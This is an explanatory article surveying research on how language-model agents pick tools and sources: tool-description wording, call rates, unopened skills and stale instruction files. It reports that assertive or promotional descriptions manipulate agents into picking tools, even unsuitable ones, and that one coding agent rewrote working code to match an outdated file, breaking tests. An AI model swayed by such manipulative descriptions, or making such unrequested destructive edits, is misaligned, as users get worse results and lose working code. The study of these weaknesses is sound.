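One argument for having models defer to developers even in doubtful cases comes from OpenAI, which reasons that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. A model can also be wrong about the evidence. The developer may know that the archive is out of date, and a model that overrode every instruction its search results contradicted would be easy to manipulate with a false web page. These points support following a developer's choice of source, but they give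 much less support to stating something as fact while concealing contrary evidence from the user.

The October version also has a new section on context, which covers tool results, files and memories of earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should weigh how useful such material is against risks, such as that it may be out of date, and should not use it merely because it is available. Preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. That rule concerns what people want, so it gives a model no reason to disregard a fact. Under the Spec, the model should also give full and accurate answers when asked how it used its context, which would help a user who suspected that sources had been secretly selected. These are aims, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that its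 models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a user who asks a model to follow the steps on an installation page wants it to act on that page's instructions. McCauley and colleagues make a similar distinction, using a permission checker as an example. If the system prompt instructs the model to obey an authenticated checker, the checker's decision has authority because the developer delegated it. Arriving through a tool gives no authority to a document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision.

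Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is the Claude Constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. One advantage of explicit rules is that outsiders can test them clause by clause. But even with a rule about whom to obey, the model must still judge whether a true but selective answer is honest, and that judgment depends as much on character as on the rule.

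## How does a tool's description change which tool a model picks?

When several tools could serve a request, a model chooses between them by comparing their names, descriptions and schemas. Suppose the planetarium's developer adds a second search tool, which covers a wiki written by astronomy fans. Both schemas ask for a few search words, and the model can't see the documents or code behind either tool, so it has little to compare except the names and descriptions.

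The model's choice of tool determines which sources it can use in its answer. If it searches only the wiki, the fact sheet that gives 274 moons never enters its context, so an instruction to prefer the archive has no effect.

Tools with overlapping functions are common. In records of 367,174 MCP tools, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 288 tools that send email after removing duplicates, 169 of them called `send_email`. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models on sets of equivalent tools and found that the models either repeatedly chose one provider or favoured tools that came earlier in the context.

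### Two tools with the same function

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, measured how much editing a tool's description can change which tool a model picks. They took a public set of requests, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool with the same interface but a different description, so either tool could handle the request.

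Faghih and colleagues compared how often models used a tool with an edited description and the same tool with its original description. They counted a tool as used if the model called it at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. Among the single edits, assertive claims had the largest effect, and GPT-4.1 used the edited tool up to 7 times as often as the original. With several edits combined, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than 10 times as often. Claiming that the tool was "actively maintained" also raised its use strongly, and mentioning a company such as OpenAI or Google increased it as well.

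These ratios can make the gain in a tool's traffic sound larger than it is. If a model calls exactly one tool per request, a ratio of 10 to 1 means that the edited tool gets about 91% of the calls, and 7 to 1 means about 88%. Without the edit it would have had about half, so even at 10 to 1 its traffic has not quite doubled.

Faghih and colleagues controlled for order by running every pair twice, once with the edited tool first and once with the original first. A model that always picked the first tool would choose each version once, a score of 1 to 1, whatever the edit. A preference for position therefore can't be mistaken for an effect of wording, although it can make a real effect harder to detect.

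When the strongest edits were tested against one another on 17 models, assertive claims and combined edits did best overall. Claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models, and larger models and reasoning models were still susceptible. These tests rank the edits but don't show how much each one would increase a tool's selection over the same tool with a plain description.

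### Which qualities of a description matter

An assertive claim contains almost no information about the tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied more ordinary differences in quality. They used GPT-4o mini to compare descriptions with code from 10,831 MCP servers, and sorted the problems it found into 18 kinds under four dimensions:

- **Functionality:** the description makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it.
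- **Accuracy:** the description matches the code.
- **Completeness:** it covers parameters, return values and side effects.
- **Conciseness:** it leaves out repetition and irrelevant detail.

The most common defect was a tool name shared with other tools (7,894 cases). In the other three dimensions, the most common were wrong parameter meanings (3,449), missing descriptions of return values (3,093) and irrelevant details (2,904). A language model identified these defects, so the counts are estimates.

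Wang, Li and colleagues tested how descriptions affect selection using ten kinds of server. They kept the code fixed and had a model write descriptions that were good or poor in one dimension. GPT-4o mini then chose tools for 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a file path. Each tool had a random identifier, so its name could not influence the choice.

| Dimension | Selected when good | Selected when poor | Difference |
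|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

The paper's headline figures of 11.6% and 8.8% are percentage-point differences in how often the model selected a tool, not in how often it completed a task. The effect of functionality is large in relative terms, since a good description made selection nearly three times as likely. The selection rates look low, probably because the model was choosing among many descriptions. The eight rates add up to 89.4%, which would fit a choice among all eight versions at once.

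The result for accuracy is odd, because the model never saw the code and couldn't have known which descriptions were accurate. It was presumably responding to other features of the accurate descriptions, such as precise statements about parameters and limits. An equally detailed false description might have worked just as well.

The model also seems to have used the details sensibly. Functionality mattered most for vague requests (a difference of 14.2 points) and less for fully specified ones (9.5 points). Completeness mattered more for fully specified requests (8.3 points) than for vague ones (3.6 points). Details about parameters are more useful when a request specifies exactly what the user needs.

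In a second experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers with similar functions and rewrote one server's description in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o mini picked the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but a better baseline would be how often the model picked the same servers before the rewrite, which they don't report. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model.

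### Descriptions based on what a tool does

A developer can't always write an accurate description in advance. Nobody knows exactly which queries a search engine will handle badly, for example. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, tested whether a model could write better descriptions by watching tools in use. Their method, ToolObserver, works in rounds:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks with the current descriptions, which may be empty.
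2. A second model, the editor, reads the records of these attempts in batches and proposes new descriptions. It also sees the correct answers or a score.
3. The editor merges the proposals, keeping observations that recur across batches.

In two of the test environments, GPT-5 has to choose between tools. In one, it plays chess by getting each move from one of several chess engines. In the other, it answers hard research questions using nine anonymous search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection. The table shows GPT-5's results with uninformative, rewritten and true descriptions.

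| Task and measure | Uninformative | Rewritten | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three engines of different strength: picked the strongest | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Four engines for different phases of the game: picked the right one | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Nine search tools: correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Nine search tools and a general one: correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

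The third row is the most relevant to retrieval. The search tools and documents stayed the same, but with true descriptions GPT-5 answered more questions correctly and made 7.0 searches per question instead of 10.0. The rewritten descriptions recovered most of this gain. They improved the result by only about two questions out of 747 when a general search tool was also available.

A description based on observing a tool in use can still be wrong. A chess engine meant for openings played random legal moves in every other phase, but ToolObserver's description recommended it for simplified positions, "especially endgames". That recommendation was apparently based on random results that looked like a pattern.

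Play2Prompt, another method of rewriting descriptions, gave the second-strongest engine's search depth as eight half-moves but described the strongest engine's depth only as fixed. GPT-5 then consistently chose the second-strongest engine, a reasonable mistake given the descriptions, and picked the strongest just 0.25% of the time. Hallinan and colleagues attribute this to the stronger engine's vaguer description.

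### Renaming tools for small models

Small models have a further problem, which is that they sometimes call a tool that doesn't exist because they write a plausible name instead of the one in the schema. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, addressed this by changing the names. They show the model a description of the tool and have it suggest a name 32 times. For each suggestion they count how many of the others are similar, and they keep the one with the most similar companions. Two names count as similar if the number of single-character edits between them is at most

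limit = 0.2 × (length of the longest suggestion)

If the longest suggestion has 20 characters, the limit is four edits. A dense cluster of similar names suggests that the pattern was common in the model's training data.

They tested the method on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the new names, Llama 3.2 3B correctly identified that no available tool was suitable in 60.6% of cases, up from 43.6%. On tasks that needed several tools, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 78.7% to 88.3%, but Qwen2.5-3B fell from 75.1% to 72.6%. Calls to tools that didn't exist fell by 80%. Names that two software specialists chose by hand did about as well on some of the tasks.

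These tasks had right answers, so the changes are gains and losses in accuracy, which Faghih and colleagues could not measure in their experiment. The tools did the same thing under either name, and much of the benefit apparently came from familiarity.

### Newer models

Names seem to matter much less to larger, more recent models. Li, Qiao and Gao ran their own experiments in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Each comparison offered two, three or five tools that could all do the job and changed one thing: the server name, tool name, description or parameter schema. They estimated the effect of each change separately from the effect of position with the formula

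probability of picking tool i = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) ÷ (sum of the same term over all tools)

where xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the edited version and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of the edit, and γᵢ is the effect of being in position i. For Claude, adding explanations of the parameters or return values to a tool that creates issue reports gave a β of 1.72. This multiplies the odds of selection by e^1.72, or about 5.6.

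When models chose among three tools, fuller descriptions had a clear effect in 21 of 30 combinations of task and model, always positive. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29. Parameter schemas had the largest effect overall. In a comparison of two email tools, renaming the field `to` as `recipient_id` cut the tool's selection rate to between 1% and 10%, while `receiver` left it at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an account number. The models stopped avoiding the tool when both tools had the same written explanation of the field, which supports this interpretation.

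A tool's position could still affect the choice more than its wording. When two tools for placing orders differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one at least 92% of the time. Claude always picked the first tool in that task, even when the second had the fuller description. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons before choosing might behave differently.

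Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, directly replicated two of the 2025 edits from Faghih and colleagues, the assertive claim and a combined edit, as preliminary checks on GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. With either edit, both models picked the edited tool more often, by more than chance would explain.

### Good judgment or a weakness?

A model that ignored tool descriptions would choose badly. The search experiment in OpaqueToolsBench supports this, since better descriptions led to more correct answers. Li and colleagues found similar evidence using two email tools, one of which had an optional field for copying in another recipient. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models mostly picked the tool listed first. When it did, all five models picked the tool with the extra field every time, even when it was listed second.

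Sensitivity to descriptions is a weakness when nobody checks what providers write, and some descriptions claim that a tool does more than its code can do. Experiments with interchangeable tools can't show whether this sensitivity helps or harms a model's choices, because no choice is wrong. A better test offers one tool that can do the job and one that can't, then adds persuasive but uninformative text to the description of the tool that can't.

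Wang did this with praise such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", which contains no numbers or statements of what the tool can do. Between two equally capable tools, four kinds of praise together raised selection of the praised tool by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 43 for mini. A single superlative raised it about as much as a concrete specification, such as the resolution of a forecast. That is not clearly an error, since the model could verify neither statement and the tools were otherwise equal. The results for tools that couldn't do the job are more telling:

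| Why the praised tool was unsuitable | Model | Picked without praise | Picked with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong region or language | GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong region or language | GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% |
| Numerical limit too low | GPT-5.4 nano | 16% | 51% |
| Numerical limit too low | GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 21% |

Both models correctly used plain statements of what each tool covered, no matter how much the wrong tool was praised. Praise did mislead them when they had to compare numbers. Difficulty with the comparison doesn't fully explain these errors, because Nano picked the capable tool 84% of the time when neither description contained praise, but only 49% when the weaker tool's description did. When the descriptions listed the tools' limits in separate labelled fields, with no sales text, Nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time.

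Praise in a tool's description could lead a model to retrieve too few sources. In a web-search task that needed 15 sources, one tool returned up to 20 results and the other only 5. Adding praise to the description of the 5-result tool raised the share of times nano picked it from 8% to 68%, and mini from 0% to 43%. An agent that picked this tool and searched once would have at most a third of the sources it needed.

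Wang separated numerical limits from coverage only after seeing the data. The main studies also tested only two small models, which chose between two tools. An earlier, exploratory experiment suggests that sales language affects more models than those two. All five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, picked a tool with a sales-heavy description more often than one with a neutral description, although the sales text was also longer and included words that hinted at capabilities. Claude also picked a tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials.

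Choosing a tool by its position is harder to defend as good judgment, and the effect of position isn't consistent. In Wang's exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutrally described tools only 21% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the same model strongly favoured the first tool in several tasks. The direction evidently depends on the setting, so a developer can't correct for it by always putting the preferred tool in the same place.

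A system prompt disclosing that some tools were commercial partners reduced selection of the sales-heavy tool only for Claude, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label on the tool itself worked better, reducing selection by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. Wang therefore recommends that the directories where agents find tools list each tool's limits in fixed fields, hide sales text from the agent and vary the order in which tools appear. Faghih and colleagues suggest basing selection on records of how tools have performed. Both proposals would give the model evidence that doesn't depend solely on the provider's wording, provided that someone makes sure the fields and records are accurate.

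## What makes a model open a source instead of answering without it?

Some models search the web far more often than others, even when all of them can search and get the same prompts. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 825 of them, Grok 4.3 on 766, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 584 and GPT-5.3-chat on 140.

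Some of this variation could come from the companies' instructions about when to search. To test this, Amani and colleagues took the search instructions from three OpenAI models' system prompts, which outsiders had extracted and published, and tried each set on each model. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 1,000, for which the model searched.

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1 mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
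|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

o4-mini searched on 156 fewer prompts with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions than with its own. It still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat did, so the choice of model affected how often it searched more than the instructions did.

### When a call is worth making

None of these counts shows which model behaved best, because a search can be unnecessary or even harmful. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, judge a tool call by three things:

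- **Need:** whether the model would fail to give an acceptable answer without the tool.
- **Utility:** how much the tool improves or worsens the answer.
- **Affordability:** whether the improvement justifies the cost of the call.

They measure utility by running each question both ways:

utility = score with the tool − score without it

A model should make a search call when the expected benefit outweighs any drawbacks of the call. If there are no drawbacks, any expected benefit is enough. Even when the model needs outside information, a call may not help, because the search may return nothing useful.

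In one test, seven models described 500 named subjects taken from real chat logs, and a language model scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. The table covers five of the models, with call rates in parentheses. For each question, the last column uses the better of two answers, one with search and one without.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
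|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B (instruct) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 13 points. GPT-5.5 searched 32% of the time, close to the ideal 39%, but scored no better than it would have without searching, so it was evidently searching on the wrong questions. The hindsight scores are somewhat too high as a target because they take the better of two answers, which also rewards lucky variation in the answers and the scoring.

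The results for GPT-OSS-120B show why searching every time isn't ideal either. Without searching, it gave poor or middling answers to 350 of the 500 questions, and searching improved 44% of those answers. It answered the other 150 well, and searching made 32% of those answers worse.

Amani and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary chat prompts. On prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, searching raised its average factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5. Claude searched nearly six times as often, and its score fell from 3.41 without search to 3.29 with it. This drop is small, and the scoring model came within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time. Still, there is no sign that the extra searches made Claude's answers more factual. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that models averaged 0.62 searches per question when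 0.36 would have been enough.

### How the wording of a request changes the call rate

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured how often a model calls a tool when only the wording around the question changes. They used five kinds of task and varied the tool descriptions and answer instructions on two of them. One had 504 questions about molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has, and the other had 504 questions about graphs (networks of points and links), such as how many links a graph contains. Every question had four options, and a tool could work out the answer directly. On the molecule questions, models that called a tool were right at least 97% of the time.

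The prompt began with a description of the tools. To use one, the model wrote a line such as `CALL ring_count()`, and the software added a line with the result. After the description came the question, in one of five wordings. The wordings differed in the order of their parts and in how they asked for the answer:

1. "Answer with the letter of the correct option only."
2. "Reply with a single letter."
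3. "Respond with only the option letter."
4. "The answer is one of A, B, C, D. Give the letter."
5. "Output just the letter of the best candidate."

The wordings changed how often models used tools, even though none of them mentions tools. For example, when asked how many atoms other than hydrogen a molecule contains, Qwen3-8B called the counting tool under four of the five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the other wording, it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of space and got the answer wrong. When the experimenters put the tool's result in the prompt, it answered correctly under all five.

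Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also wrote three versions of the tool description. The table gives average call rates on the molecule questions, followed in parentheses by the gap in percentage points between the wordings with the highest and lowest call rates.

| Model | Description 1 | Description 2 | Description 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% (43) | 97% (7) | 88% (34) |
| Phi-4 | 50% (27) | 94% (6) | 64% (30) |
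| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% (22) | 100% (0) | 98% (11) |

With Description 2, all three models called the tool nearly every time, and the question's wording made almost no difference. On graphs, Phi-4's call rate rose from 45% to 92%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski print only Description 1, so readers can't tell what made Description 2 work.

The quality of the tool had no such effect. The three models called it just as often when the experimenters made half of its results wrong. This is expected because a model decides whether to call the tool before it sees the result, and these models started afresh on each question. A high call rate is therefore not evidence that a tool is reliable.

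### The clause about the answer's format

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the request for a letter was responsible by replacing the end of all five wordings with the same sentence. The table shows the range in call rate before and after the replacement, in percentage points.

| Model | Graphs, original endings | Graphs, same ending | Molecules, original endings | Molecules, same ending |
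|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 9 | 22 | 8 |
| Phi-4 | 34 | 31 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 21 | 43 | 35 |

Once the endings matched, Qwen2.5-72B's range was zero because it called a tool on every question. With the original endings, it had called a tool on at most 3% of questions under "Respond with only the option letter" and on 61% to 100% under the other four wordings.

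This is probably because a tool call in this setup is a line of ordinary text, so a model that has to respond with only a letter would break that instruction by writing the call. But this can't be the whole explanation, since "Output just the letter of the best candidate" is an equivalent instruction and did not stop the model from calling. The clause also explains little of the variation in Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. Across the six models in the main experiment, the wordings that lowered call rates in one model were mostly different from those that lowered them in another, so a developer can't predict the effect just by reading the prompt. In the planetarium, "Answer with a number only" might stop the model from searching the archive as well as shorten the reply.

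Moving the tool description into the system prompt made Qwen3-8B call a tool on every molecule question under all five wordings, but it widened the range of Llama's tool-call rates across those wordings from 22 points to 52.

A model's native tool-calling format, which keeps calls separate from the answer, worked better. With it, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B called a tool on every molecule question. On tasks where the tool supplied only part of the answer, call rates still varied with the wording. Mistral's ranged from 28% to 90% on questions about financial tables, and Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84% on mathematics problems.

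Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, offer a partial explanation based on Qwen3-8B's internal state. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" one. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often changing one verb changes whether the model calls a tool.

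Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and found that the text showing how to format a tool call was enough to make the model call the tool almost every time, whichever verb the request used. When the prompt also included the tool's schema, the verb affected whether the model called the tool. It therefore seems that this model calls the tool by default once it has seen the format, and that certain words make it less likely to do so.

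Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of request. This gave them a vector, a list of numbers they could add to the model's state or subtract from it. They tested it in simulated customer-service conversations with many tools, unrelated to the original coding requests. Adding the vector produced a tool call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, while subtracting a random vector of the same size stopped only 1.5%. Many kinds of wording may therefore affect the decision through the same internal signal. An instruction to give only a letter could be one such wording, but they did not test that.

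### Why this matters for ranking models

If a tool nearly always gives the right answer, a model's score depends largely on how often it calls the tool. For any one wording,

accuracy = accuracy without a call + call rate × (accuracy with a call − accuracy without a call)

Suppose a model is right on 50% of the questions it answers alone and 98% of those for which it calls the tool. With a call rate of 50% its accuracy is 74%, and with a call rate of 94% it is 95%. This is close to what happened with Phi-4, which scored 75% on the molecule questions when it could choose whether to call and 98% when the experimenters supplied the tool's result. (The formula describes the scores but doesn't prove that the calls caused the difference, because a model may call on easier or harder questions.)

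A benchmark that uses a single wording can therefore rank models by how readily they call a tool under that wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared all 15 pairs of their six main models. In 4 pairs on the molecule questions and 4 on the questions about music scores, one model led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. No pair reversed this way when the models answered without tools. For a typical pair on molecules, the gap in accuracy varied by 17 points across the wordings when the models could call tools, and by 2 points when they received the tool results in the prompt.

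Testing with only one wording would have done fairly little harm in practice. Someone who chose the best model that way would on average have lost 3 points of accuracy on the music questions and less than 1 point on the other tasks. The experiment was also limited to five wordings and open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Even so, it seems sensible to follow Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's advice to test several wordings, report the call rate beside the accuracy, and run the same questions with the tool's results supplied. If a model does well only when it is given the results, its problem is in obtaining them.

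### Documentation that a coding agent didn't open

In January 2026 the web company Vercel tested whether a coding agent would open a skill when it needed the instructions inside. The agent had to write code for Next.js 16, Vercel's web framework, using features too new to be in the model's training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that in 56% of cases the agent never opened the documentation skill.

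| Setup | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill available | 53% |
| Skill available, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation always in context | 100% |

The agent opened the skill more than 95% of the time when AGENTS.md, a project file that is always in the agent's context, included an instruction to explore the project first and then invoke the skill.

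Even when the agent opened the skill, the wording of the instruction affected its work. With "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, followed its patterns closely and overlooked parts of the project. In one task it wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first, it got both right. The wording changed the order in which the agent read the documentation and the project, which the rate of skill calls doesn't measure. Vercel gives only this one example and doesn't report pass rates for the two wordings.

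The best setup in Vercel's tests put an 8-kilobyte index in AGENTS.md, listing where to find each documentation file. The agent still has to open those files, so Vercel's main explanation, that the agent no longer has to decide whether to look something up, is only partly right. The index also came with an instruction to prefer retrieved information over what the model learned in training. Vercel did not test the index without that instruction, so either could have produced the improvement.

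Vercel was also testing documentation for its own product on its own tasks, and there were probably few of them. It doesn't state the number, but 19 is the smallest that fits all the published pass rates. If there were 19, the difference between 79% and 100% is four tasks, and by McNemar's test a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The difference between 53% and 100% would be nine tasks, which is much less likely to occur by chance. Vercel also suggests that an unopened skill may distract the agent, because the score on one part of the tests fell from 63% to 58%, but with 19 tasks that drop would be a single task.

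Broader tests confirm that agents often leave skills unopened, though the rate varies widely. In *SkillsBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened a relevant skill in 99.2% of trials in OpenAI's Codex program and 92.0% in OpenHands. Kimi K2.6 did so in 57.9%. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) applied a stricter standard by measuring how often the agent opened every skill chosen for the task. Claude did so in 49% of runs, and in 31% when the experimenters added irrelevant skills.

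An agent can sometimes answer well without opening a skill. In *mimeo* (2026), an agent opened a skill describing an expert's approach in only 5 of 16 runs, but its answers covered the required points about as well as when the description was always in its context. Models also don't always judge well when to open a skill. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) found that most open models loaded a skill about as often whether or not the right one was among the candidates.

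Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a much larger test of wording in *Skill Roulette*, with 20,400 trials using two models in four coding programs. They will vary how much detail a skill's name and description contain, and compare "Use skills where relevant" with "You must use available skills". They will also give these instructions when no available skill fits the task, to learn whether forceful wording makes agents open irrelevant ones. Most conditions have only ten trials for each task and setup, so comparing two of them can detect only differences of 40 points or more.

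### What a short preview adds

A model has only a preview to help it choose what to open, such as a skill's description or the lines under a search result. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a few words of preview help. Their search agent first sees a card for each web page, with the title, the section headings and a snippet of up to 25 words that match the search, and then chooses which sections to read. For the test, they removed the snippets and left everything else the same.

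| Question set | Correct with snippets | Correct without | Model runs per question with snippets | Model runs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.3% | 42.4% | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| MuSiQue | 29.2% | 24.9% | 32.6 | 35.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 37.2% | 30.4% | 62.2 | 66.1 |

Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points without the snippets, even though the agent took more steps. This would make sense if the agent had become worse at choosing what to read, since a heading such as "History" gives a section's subject but doesn't show whether the section answers the question. In a much smaller case study, *Representation Affects Retrieval*, Dela Rosa (2026) ran a video agent once on each of six tasks. The agent picked the right skill on all six when its prompt gave full details of every skill, but on only four when the prompt gave one-line listings.

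The snippets in the search experiment may have given the agent evidence as well as a guide to what to open. The software chose them because they shared words with the search, so some probably contained a fact the agent needed. Removing them would then take away both kinds of help. An experimenter could separate the two effects by deleting only the snippets that state part of the answer.

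## Do models use a description in place of the source it describes?

A model can use a description in place of its source in two ways. It can skip the source, answering from the description without opening the source at all. It can also discount the source, opening it but still following the description where the two disagree.

An instruction to search before answering could prevent a model from skipping the source, but a model that discounts the source needs a rule about whether to follow the description or the source. Skipping the source saves a search and does no harm if the description is right. A low call rate isn't enough to show that an agent is using the description in place of the source, because an agent that doesn't open a skill may be relying on the skill's description, its training or neither.

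### A test that would separate them

Suppose a visitor asks in what year the planetarium bought its telescope, and the archive's records give 1994. No model can know the date from training because the planetarium is invented. The experimenter keeps the question and the archive the same and changes only the search tool's description:

| Version | Description of the tool |
|---|---|
| Absent | None, only the name `search_archive` |
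| Short | "Searches the planetarium's records." |
| Detailed | "Searches the planetarium's records, including the purchase of its telescope in 1994." |
| Detailed and wrong | The same, but with 1989 |

In each trial the experimenter records whether the model called the tool and which year it gave. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials with the wrong description, the model answers 1989 without searching in 30. In the other 70 it searches and finds the record, then answers 1994 in 63 and 1989 in 7. The skipping rate is 30 ÷ 100 = 30%, and the discounting rate is 7 ÷ 70 = 10%. Someone who looked only at the years would count 37 wrong answers and might not realise that an instruction to search could prevent at most 30 of them.

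If the model searches less often with either detailed description than with the short one, the detail itself discourages searching. The model can't tell the two detailed versions apart until it searches, so it should search about equally often with both.

The 10% could be too low, because a model may search mainly when it already doubts the description. The experimenter could check this by running the search in every trial and placing the record in the input. Swapping the two years in half of the trials would keep the result from depending on which year looks more plausible.

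No published experiment appears to run this test with tool descriptions, file summaries or document abstracts, so the available evidence is indirect. Some designs come close. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents judge a paper better when they can read its full text as well as its abstract, but this doesn't require an abstract that contradicts its paper. *RubricRefine* (2026) deletes up to three quarters of each tool description, or replaces the names of the inputs with meaningless ones, while leaving the tools and the correct answers unchanged. This makes it harder to write a correct call, but doesn't give the model a false answer to repeat.

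### Instruction files that have gone out of date

The closest experiments use coding agents. A project's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, partly describes code that the agent can read, and the file often stays the same when the code changes.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code conflicted on conventions. For example, the file might specify `print` for messages while all the existing code used `logging`. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. In half of the runs, the user's own instruction file had an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code if the documentation conflicted with it, and to report any inconsistencies.

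| Agent | Choices that followed the file | Choices that followed the code | Followed the code, with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.4% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 93.9% | 0.8% | 88.3% |

Claude Code had noticed the conflict. Without the extra sentence, it pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, while Codex CLI did so in only 2 of 80. In 20 of its runs, Codex CLI changed working code to match the file, which broke the project's tests 17 times.

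This may not be discounting, although it looks like it, because a line such as "Use print()" is an instruction as well as a description. It could be the team's plan for new code, in which case following it would be right. Xu and Wu explain the result by rank, because the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as a tool result. Their extra sentence removes the ambiguity, and the agents' quick reversal suggests that they had been following the file as an instruction more than relying on it as a description. A year in a tool description is not an instruction, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to what would happen in the planetarium.

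Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied lines that are easier to check. They found three real projects whose instruction files still gave an old path after the code had moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs in these projects with the line giving the path unchanged, corrected or removed. These conditions resemble the wrong, right and absent descriptions in the planetarium test. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

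| What the line gives | Outdated line | Corrected line | No line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

None of the bugs in the last project required that file, which probably explains the zeros. In the other two projects, the agents usually acted on the line before checking it. Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs even though the bug report named the correct module.

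But the agents soon stopped relying on the description. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agent later reached the right place, typically within two calls. Success in fixing the bugs was nearly the same with all three versions. These results count against discounting, at least when following the description leads to an obvious failure. A less obvious failure occurred in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated test command, where the first check of the fix ran no tests but the software reported success. Sonnet later ran real tests in all 19 runs.

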